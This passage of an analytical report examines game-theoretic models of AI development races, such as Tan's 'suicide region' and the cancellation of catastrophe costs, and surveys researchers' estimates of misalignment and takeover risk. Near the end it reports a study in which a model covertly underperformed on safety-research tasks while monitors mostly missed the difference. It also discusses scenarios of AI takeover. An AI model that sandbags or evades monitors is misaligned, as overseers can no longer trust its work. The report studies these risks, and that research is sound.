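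When μ is 1, the average lead between two teams is 1/3, so the average risk at full enmity is 67%. It is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability. Each then chooses a safety equal to half its capability, and the winner's capability is 2/3 on average. With other values of enmity and μ, the two cases differ:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
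|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.16 | 1 | 0% | 43% | 15% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a race more dangerous, and in every row the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. But when enmity is low, teams that already know their own capabilities can reduce the risk by learning each other's, because many pairs discover that they are too far apart in capability to compete.

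The 43% in the last row is somewhat suspect, because the same formula puts the risk above 33% whenever there is any enmity at all. The risk stays this high because the smallest difference in score decides the race, so even mildly hostile teams have a reason to undercut each other on safety.

### How a challenger makes the leader dangerous

A leader with no challenger would choose full safety. With a lead of 0.3 at full enmity, a challenger raises the risk from 0% to 70%, even though the challenger never builds anything. In terms of the haste multiplier, p1 is 0 and p2 is 0.7, so there is no limit to how many times more dangerous the joint race can be. The extra danger here results from the leader's choice, whereas it is an assumption in the extended version of RAND's model.

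The decision to enter such a race can be a game of chicken (derived here). Suppose each team's enmity is 0.5, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and each values a world in which nobody builds the AI at 0.6. Restraint now means staying out of the race. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Laggard stays out | Laggard enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stays out** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 1 |
| **Leader enters** | 1, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1 |

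Each team wants to enter if the other stays out, and to stay out if the other enters. If the lead were more than 0.25, the leader would enter regardless of what the laggard did, and the laggard would do better to stay out. At full enmity, the laggard would have no reason to stay out.

Staying out has to be a visible and lasting commitment. If the laggard only pretended to withdraw and the leader then chose full safety, the laggard could return with a safety level just below 0.9 and win. So a sensible leader would keep cutting safety until it was sure its rival had withdrawn for good.

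### When a small lead is not enough to win

In practice, luck also affects who finishes first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model through a number, m, called decisiveness. When m is 2, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning. When m is 10, it has a 73% chance. As m grows without limit, the team with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Decisiveness is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' technological uncertainty (m = 1/σ).

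If two rivals know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to 1 (derived here). At full enmity, they keep full safety when m is 2, but run a 50% risk when m is 4 and an 80% risk when m is 10.

The freedom to choose any level of safety also changes Roussel and colleagues' results. With σ at 0.1 and B at 0, equal rivals would choose these risks (also derived here):

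| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Enmity | Game if racing means a 15% risk | Risk if rivals choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | 60% |
| 2 | 0.33 | Stag hunt | 40% |
| 3 | 0.25 | Stag hunt | 20% |
| 4 | 0.2 | Stag hunt | 0% |

When D is 2, racing alone at a 15% risk gives a state a payoff of 0.45, less than the 0.50 it gets if both states pause. But a state that could race alone at a 5% risk would get 0.53. Its rival would then want to cut safety too, and the cuts would continue until both ran a 40% risk. A race that looks like a stag hunt when states face an all-or-nothing choice can behave like a prisoner's dilemma when they can cut safety a little at a time.

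When D is 4 and both states are running a 15% risk, neither gains by moving to full safety alone, but each gains by being slightly safer than the other. They can therefore return to full safety in small steps without first having to trust each other, provided the race lasts long enough for them to adjust.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge depends on decisiveness (m). In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is riskier only when m is above 6. Below that, evenly matched rivals gain little by cutting safety and quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only that it is weak keeps taking risks.

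They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology becomes better understood. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It later carried out the first atomic test even though the physicist Edward Teller feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but by 1942 the United States was also at war, which would have raised enmity too.

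The paper's example of private information is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A mistaken belief about who was behind was enough to speed up the race. However, the example is about how many weapons were built, so it is weaker evidence about safety work.

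The risk rises further if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. If the safety of both teams counts equally, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula implies that the two uninformed teams that chose a safety of 1/2 would instead choose 1/4, raising the risk from 50% to 75%. They would choose less safety because a cut gives a team the same advantage in the race but does only half as much damage to its own chance of success.

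### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a race can be more dangerous when one state is behind, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a known lead always makes the race safer. They model when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader's level, the laggard uses the technology while still behind. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

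Hostility and capability both affect whether a laggard should gamble (the numbers in this example and the next are derived here). Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, but if it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The gamble is worthwhile if its enmity is above 0.33 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. If its chance of winning is only 2% and the risk of disaster is the same, its enmity has to be above 0.83.

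Stafford and colleagues also warn of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. Suppose a state with an enmity of 0.3 can deploy either a cautious system, with a 20% chance of winning and a 2% risk of disaster, or a powerful one, with a 50% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster. It prefers the cautious system. If safety research cuts the powerful system's risk to 12%, the state switches to it, raising the risk of disaster from 2% to 12%.

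At an enmity of 0.6, the state would have used the powerful system even before the safety research, so the same research would lower the risk from 20% to 12%. Partial progress on safety can therefore raise the risk among cautious rivals, though it lowers it among reckless ones.

### How much speed, and at what risk

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, treat the speed gained by skipping safety and the risk incurred as two separate numbers. A developer that ignores safety works v times as fast (their symbol is s). It also has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its winnings. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. If two safe developers split a prize of 1, the payoffs are:

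- R = 1/2
- T = (1 − p)v
- P = (1 − p)v/2
- S = 0

v appears in T and P because Han and colleagues average the prize over the length of the race, so a faster developer earns more per unit of time. Mutual safety is better than mutual haste when p is above 1 − 1/v.

To find which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Safety spreads when R + S is greater than T + P, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5 the two boundaries are 33% and 78%, and both follow correctly from the payoffs. They call the range between these boundaries the dilemma zone, and argue that a short race needs regulation only in that range.

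That zone contains two different games. Racing against a safe rival stops being worthwhile at 1 − 1/(2v), a boundary derived here:

| Speed multiple (v) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Safety spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | below 17% | 17% to 58% | above 58% | above 72% |
| 1.5 | below 33% | 33% to 67% | above 67% | above 78% |
| 3 | below 67% | 67% to 83% | above 83% | above 89% |

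At v = 1.5 and a risk of 70%, if both developers are safe, neither has a reason to switch. But a developer would need to be 82% sure that its rival will be safe before choosing safety itself, so unsafe behavior still tends to prevail. The risk at which safety spreads rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from the rest.

These thresholds are very high, mainly because a developer can lose no more than its winnings in a setback. Han and colleagues find that the thresholds for a short race stay the same if the safe rival suffers the setback too. This offers little reassurance, because a safe developer facing a faster rival had almost no chance of winning the prize and so has almost nothing to lose. If a catastrophe also subtracts 2 from each developer's payoff on the same scale, and is equally likely whether one or both ignore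 safety, the race at v = 1.5 is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 9% and 29% (derived here). *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game in which a developer that loses the race avoids the setback, however reckless it was.

Han and colleagues find that developers can be too careful in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize. In their example without monitoring, both developers do better if both skip safety when the risk of a setback is below 50%, yet safety can spread from a risk of 25% upwards among developers who copy their rival's last move. But the payoff formula exempts these copiers from the setback, even though they skip safety from the second round onwards when facing an unsafe rival. If they bore the same risk as other unsafe developers, the 25% threshold would rise to 50% and developers would no longer be too careful.

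### Whether safety really costs speed

All these models assume that safety work slows a developer down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this condition explicit in its claim that competition drives alignment work to the bare minimum if that work slows the growth of capability.

The length of the delay matters as much as whether there is one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In one example, cutting the share for capability research from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns and the lab's total supply keeps growing in the meantime.

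But spending more on safety reduces the danger less than slowing down does. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1%. The 75% is an illustration that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the comparison still suggests that waiting is the safety measure rivals would find hardest to adopt.

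In Gan's model, slower development isn't always safer. If all the danger came from having powerful systems in use, and its rate were constant for a given level of safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure. Slowing down helps when the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the longer exposure.

Some safety work also makes AI more capable, or at least more useful. Alignment researchers helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, which made the models much better at following instructions. Customers pay for reliable systems, and engineers who understand why a system fails can often improve it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others in which investments in safety and research progress complement each other.

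Suppose Armstrong and colleagues' model is changed so that the first 0.4 of safety doesn't slow a team down (results derived here). A laggard then gains nothing by going below 0.4, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep a safety of 0.7. At full enmity, the risk falls from 70% to 30%. For two equal rivals, it falls from 100% to 60%, and competition still removes all the safety that would slow them down. Developers will do the profitable safety work anyway, so the game they are in depends on other safety measures, such as a long test that delays a launch or a decision not to release a finished system.

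When safety research moves faster, a firm that waits for it gives up less of its lead, so a smaller risk of disaster can be enough to deter constant racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms can pause and resume, suppose the disaster rate is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2. By their formula, constant racing stops being an equilibrium when the disaster rate is above 1 if safety research moves at half of the firms' top speed, and above 0.2 if it moves at nine-tenths of that speed.

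Labs also have less reason to cut safety if the extra speed gives them no advantage over rivals. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the danger is greatest when two equal teams can see each other's capability, because a team that cuts safety keeps the whole advantage. Real labs fall well short of Gan's ideal because they publish findings late and keep some private.

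## Tan's model: a catastrophe that both suffer whoever causes it

A country that takes its time over safety is still in danger if its rival deploys an unsafe AI first. The finance researcher David Tan models this problem in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026). He concludes that once a race is under way, a larger catastrophe deters neither side, because each would suffer it no matter who deployed.

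In Tan's model, two countries are close to AGI, and the game ends when one of them deploys it. That country is the leader and the other is the follower. Racing means trying to deploy first, and restraint means not deploying.

### How the catastrophe cancels

The leader pays a cost, I, to deploy. With probability π, the AGI is aligned and produces a prize, V. The follower gets a share S of the prize and the leader gets the rest. (In this section, S is always this share and never the sucker's payoff.) If the AGI is misaligned, each country loses D. The payoffs are:

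- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Leading is better than following whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80% and the winner takes everything, so S is 0:

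| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Leader | Follower | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 |
| 350 | 0 | −70 | 70 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

When D is 1,000, a country that deploys loses 130 on average. It deploys anyway, because it would lose 200 on average if its rival deployed instead.

The probability of a catastrophe does not cancel out completely, because a misaligned AGI produces no prize. In this example, following becomes better than leading if the chance of alignment is below 10% (derived here). This is a very weak deterrent, since two countries that both put the chance of misalignment at 85% would still race.

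An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives policymakers a somewhat different version of the argument, in which states race because they consider certain defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Tan's equations don't require such an extreme preference. A follower that loses safely gets 0, which is far better than a catastrophe, but following doesn't make a safe outcome any more likely.

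### The suicide region

Two values of the prize are important in the model. At the preemption threshold, leading and following are equally good:

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

At the survival threshold, the leader breaks even:

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

If the preemption threshold is lower, there is a range of prizes for which a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". In the example with D at 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, which includes a prize of 100.

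Raising D by 1 raises the survival threshold by 0.25 and leaves the preemption threshold unchanged, so the region between them widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Countries still deploy for any prize above 12.5, but more of those deployments have a negative expected value.

The paper's condition for the region to exist is wrong. It requires D to be greater than (πV(1 − 2S) − I)/(1 − π), which depends on V, although neither threshold does. In a winner-takes-all race, this formula answers a different question, which is whether a particular prize is below the survival threshold. A prize of 100 is below it when D is above 350. Comparing the two thresholds directly gives the correct condition:

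D > I·S/((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proves this version. If the follower's share is 20% and the other numbers are unchanged, the region exists when D is above 16.7. If the winner takes everything, the right-hand side is 0, so any positive D is enough if there is some chance of misalignment.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that firms race above a critical market size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

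### Why a larger catastrophe can still make restraint stable

Tan's result seems to contradict RAND's finding that enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan explains that RAND models countries before a race begins, when they can still choose whether to cooperate, while he takes the rival's acceleration as given. He compares leading with following, so in his model one country always deploys. RAND also considers whether a country should race if its rival holds back.

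We can ask the same question in Tan's model (the rest of this calculation is derived here). Suppose that if both countries hold back, nobody deploys and each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of being the leader. With the same prize, cost and chance of alignment as before, the payoffs are:

| D | Deploys alone | Rival deploys alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 15 | Deadlock |
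| 250 | 20 | −50 | −15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | −165 | Stag hunt |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | −1,965 | Stag hunt |

The game becomes a stag hunt when D passes 350, which is also where a prize of 100 enters the suicide region. The thresholds match because, inside the region, a country loses by deploying against a restrained rival but gains by deploying before a rival that is about to deploy. If mutual restraint is possible and worth 0, the suicide region and the stag hunt are the same.

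A larger catastrophe also makes it easier to hold back in this stag hunt. To hold back, a country must put the chance that its rival will do the same above 78% when D is 400, above 21% when D is 1,000, and above only 1.8% when D is 10,000. Tan is right that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter a country that is certain its rival will deploy, but a large enough catastrophe can deter a country with even a little doubt.

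This affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", limited AI disasters that frighten the world without destroying it. He expects them to have little effect on a race unless they lead to new rules, because D cancels out however large the countries think it is. But a warning shot that raised both countries' estimates of D from 400 to 1,000 would greatly reduce the trust they needed for an agreement.

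Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence leads to the same conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first can expect peace and normally survives, so waiting is worth about 0. The prize that would justify a first strike has the same formula as the survival threshold in a winner-takes-all AGI race, and it rises with D. Deterrence works in the standoff but fails in the race, because a state that waits in the race can expect its rival to deploy.

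Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. His argument holds above the survival threshold, but inside the suicide region the game is a stag hunt, so good verification could be enough for an agreement to work.

### A country that thinks it is safer than its rival

Tan then considers a country that believes its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. In a winner-takes-all race, the advantage of leading becomes

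π(own) × V − I + D × (π(own) − π(rival)).

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". The catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a larger catastrophe is now a reason to race. If a country puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 70%, and D is 1,000, the premium is 100 and the advantage of leading rises from 70 to 170. At that D, a country that thought itself just two percentage points safer than its rival would give up the 10 it takes to deploy even if there were no prize.

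Tan sees this reasoning in Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, who have each presented their company as safer than its rivals. Two rivals can each believe that they are the safer one, but at least one must be wrong. The belief is especially dangerous because it most affects the people who are most worried about a catastrophe.

The premium can also be negative (derived here). An unchallenged rival may have time for safety work that neither side would do in a close race. If that makes its AGI more likely to be aligned than one the country rushes to deploy first, a larger catastrophe favors yielding. With D at 1,000, rushing to deploy first is worth −130 and yielding is worth −1,000 times the rival's chance of misalignment, so yielding is best once the rival's chance of alignment passes 87%.

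| D | Yielding is best if the rival's chance of alignment is above |
|---|---|
| 350 or less | Never |
| 500 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 80.7% |

This is equivalent to the earlier condition for yielding. The country yields if joining the race would raise the risk by more than the break-even amount, which here is 70/1,000, or 7 percentage points.

Even the more careful developer should sometimes yield, because its own project would be rushed in a race and may be less safe than a rival's unhurried one. Suppose the careful developer could reach a 95% chance of alignment with enough time but only 80% in a race, and a less careful rival would reach 88% if left alone. If D is 1,000, the careful developer does better to let the rival go first.

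The 87% threshold also holds only if a country that races is certain to deploy first. If it has only an even chance of doing so, racing is worth −165 and the threshold for yielding falls to 83.5%. Which game the countries are playing then depends on how safe a lone developer would be. If each country would have a 90% chance of alignment when unchallenged, deploying alone is worth −20 and the game is harmony. At 95%, deploying alone is worth 35 and the game is chicken.

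In 2018 OpenAI promised to yield in circumstances like these. It would stop competing with any "value-aligned", safety-conscious project that came closer to building AGI, and would assist it instead. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped this commitment from its new principles. Even the original promise applied only to a rival that OpenAI considered safe, so a company convinced that it was safer than its rivals might never have had to keep it.

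### When the cancellation holds

The catastrophe cancels out completely from a country's choice between racing and yielding if yielding changes neither the chance of misalignment nor the harm the country would suffer. This is most plausible at the very end of a close race, when both sides have a system ready and either could deploy it within days.

This assumption is less plausible earlier in the race, when a country that yields may give its rival more time for safety research. In Tan's formula, the chance of alignment is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), which rises with the time spent on safety research, τ, and the speed of learning, λ. But he compares leading and following at the same τ, as if yielding gained no time.

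Suppose it takes five years of safety research to reach an 80% chance of alignment. By the same formula, another 16 months would raise it to 87% (derived here). If D is 1,000 and an unchallenged rival would spend more than 16 months on extra safety research, yielding is best. Tan places his model in the literature on real options, which studies the value of waiting before an irreversible investment. But he leaves calculating that value to future work, and his thresholds come only from payoffs at the moment of deployment.

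Tan does discuss a case in which waiting has value. If monitoring shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can stop worrying about preemption and consider only whether its own system is safe enough. But he warns that monitoring could destabilise the race near its end, because a laggard that saw the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

The cancellation also fails if each developer's haste adds danger of its own, as in Gan's model of three labs. Each lab there ignores the two-thirds of the added loss that falls on its rivals, but its own third still gives it a reason to slow down. In Gan's main example, racing leads to catastrophe 75% of the time. The risk falls to 12% if arriving early no longer helps a lab win the commercial prize, but only to 33% if the labs still compete for the prize and each takes full account of the danger it adds. These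 results support Tan's view that competition for the prize drives the race, but not his claim that the size of the shared loss is irrelevant.

A country that yields may also be able to rely on its rival's fear of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with pausing, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so a firm that takes the lead may want to wait for safety research. Even if the rival never waits, the leader can slow down and earn only slightly less. In one example, a leader that is level with safety research slows to the pace of that research until the rival catches up, then races again. It gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. At higher levels of risk, slowing to that pace briefly is better than racing throughout, even if the rival never waits.

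Finally, the follower may suffer less than the leader. In the example with a prize of 100, yielding is best if the follower's loss from a catastrophe is at least 350 smaller than the leader's (derived here). This could be true of a serious accident confined to the leader's territory, but not of human extinction. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. That makes sense only if firms can expect to survive a rival's failed experiment. Choi et al. also find that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms use similar technology.

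### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is a deposit that the leader forfeits if its AGI is unsafe. With D at 1,000, a deposit of 1,000 would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 262.5, the original survival threshold. Tan recommends a deposit of 2D, which would raise it to 512.5, the point at which the prize covers both countries' expected losses. He admits that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, but a deposit of 350 would be enough to prevent a race for a prize of 100. The second change is to share the prize, for example through a treaty. For a prize of 100, there is no reason to go first if the follower gets more than about 44%, and a share of 49% would eliminate the whole suicide region.

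Kapelko objects that these remedies need an authority that can coerce states, which does not exist. He proposes a voluntary broker that would help labs share resources and charge them a fee for the danger their faster progress creates. The fees would pay for alignment research, which would lower the survival threshold. By his own condition, though, research alone cannot eliminate the region in a winner-takes-all race while any risk remains. Even if the follower's share is 10%, eliminating it would require about a 99.9% chance of alignment when D is 1,000.

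## Estimates of misalignment risk and of what haste adds to it

Researchers have published many estimates of how likely a misalignment catastrophe is. Far fewer have estimated how much haste adds to that risk, and most of them work on AI safety.

### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey is by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide a probability of 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most respondents also answered one of three questions about extinction. The 2024 preprint of the same title reports the mean answer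 to each of those three.

| Outcome | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

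The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A model of a race needs the probability that a particular government believes, and neither figure is obviously the right one to use. A government that trusted the median answer to the second question would put the risk below the 6% break-even level in the earlier examples, while one that trusted the mean would put it above.

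The people who were asked about extinction through loss of control (the last row) gave a median twice as high as the one for extinction from AI in general. It should be no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Other groups have given lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The AI experts in that study put it at 3%. These figures may be lower than the larger survey's 5% partly because the 2022 study's question left out disempowerment.

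At the other extreme, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of an audience at Harvard to a question adapted from the second one in the table. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend a talk on existential risk, and they answered more than two years later, after considerable progress in AI. The organisers also added "unimpeded" to the question, which some may have taken to mean that nobody slows AI down.

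A person can put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry more about something that is almost certain to happen. The findings above therefore don't necessarily conflict with a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI professionals what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% thought AI-generated misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, a larger share than for any other scenario on the list.

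### The case against the numbers

Some researchers think these surveys should not ask for such probabilities. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions encouraged "baseless speculation" because they did not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI could do or when it could do it. He also thinks such speculation distracts from harms AI is already causing. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

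Another common worry is that researchers frightened of AI were more likely to respond, since only 15% of those invited did. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it wrote individually to every author it could contact and kept the topic vague in the invitation. That should have reduced the bias, but can't rule it out.

The survey's own results give sceptics better evidence. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Others, who were asked about every occupation, gave a date of 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The form of the question also mattered. People asked how long it would take for such machines to reach a given probability said 17 years, while people asked for probabilities for particular years gave answers that implied 34. If wording can move a date by decades, it can probably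 also move a probability from 5% to 10%.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. No one has a track record of predicting AI takeovers. But this uncertainty undermines estimates near zero as much as high ones, and a government deciding whether to race relies on some estimate even if it never writes one down.

### Named estimates and the reasons for them

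*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. LeCun has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines.

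The survey in that paper found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This lack of exposure might explain some of the disagreement, since people who have never studied the arguments may underrate them. But the causation could run the other way, because people who already consider the risk high are more likely to study AI safety.

Many well-known estimates fall between the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of a 20% chance of a catastrophic result. It also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Amodei's wording could include a war or an engineered pandemic, so his estimate does not cover misalignment alone.

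The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, just as it did not in Go, where a program went from beating no professionals to losing to none within a year. It also argues that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that people could not survive a contest with it. On this view, a lone racer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, so a second racer can add little to the risk.

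Paul Christiano's view is less extreme but more urgent. Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots" and people could no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he considers the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will lower the chance by slowing development.

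A week later, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and would be significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that a superintelligence built at full speed would take over more than 30% of the time (this report's calculation).

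Christiano's main reason is that AI systems may soon improve one another so quickly that people lose control partway through. He thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during that rapid improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% in matching tasks presented as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference, which suggests that developers may find it hard to tell whether AI is doing the alignment work they are counting on.

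### Different events, dates and assumptions

These estimates differ in what they measure. The table below also includes a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety, which Gan uses as a cautious low-end figure.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Pace of development | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction | By 2100 | Not specified | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No limit | Not specified | 5% |
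| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | Not specified | 25% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Whatever he expects | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | As fast as possible | About 50% |

The same person can give very different numbers for different questions. Bensinger and colleagues quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that governments could reasonably assume a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him as putting "the existential threat" above 50%, without a time frame. He could sincerely hold both views, since the second estimate covers a longer period and perhaps a wider range of outcomes.

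In a model of a race, the probability of a catastrophe and the loss assigned to it have to refer to the same event. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes over, and half of all takeovers would kill everyone. If a country counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 and a takeover that people survive as a loss of 400, its expected loss is 70. Multiplying the 10% chance of a takeover by the loss from extinction would give 100 and overstate the case for restraint.

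Dates matter most when comparing a fast race with a slow one. Suppose that a race would produce superintelligence within three years, that a slowdown would delay it until the eighth year, and that the chance of takeover is 50% in both cases. The risk over the next three years would be 50% with the race and 0% with the slowdown, although the slowdown had only postponed the danger. Christiano's three-year figures could therefore fall sharply under a slowdown even if the eventual superintelligence were no safer. The earlier models need the total risk of each choice, whenever the catastrophe happens.

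Most surveys don't specify the pace of development, so respondents' answers include the dangers of a race or some of the benefits of regulation, depending on which they expect. Two people who agree about how dangerous racing is can then give different answers because they disagree about politics.

### How Roussel and colleagues reach 15%

In a footnote to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues explain the 15% risk they assign to a racing state. They write that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%, but that researchers consider other catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control, much more likely. They cite Grace and colleagues' finding that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of such disasters, and an earlier survey in which respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

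The first part of this argument rests on a misreading of the survey. The 5% median and the 38–51% range come from the same set of questions, all about extinction or equally bad outcomes. The larger figures are the shares of respondents who put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, so we can't infer from them whether loss of control is more likely than extinction.

A share of respondents also doesn't translate directly into a probability. If 51% of respondents gave exactly 10% and the rest gave zero, the mean would be about 5%. If the 51% were all certain of disaster and the rest gave just under 10%, the mean would be about 56%. A model could use any value between these and be equally consistent with the finding that 51% gave at least 10%.

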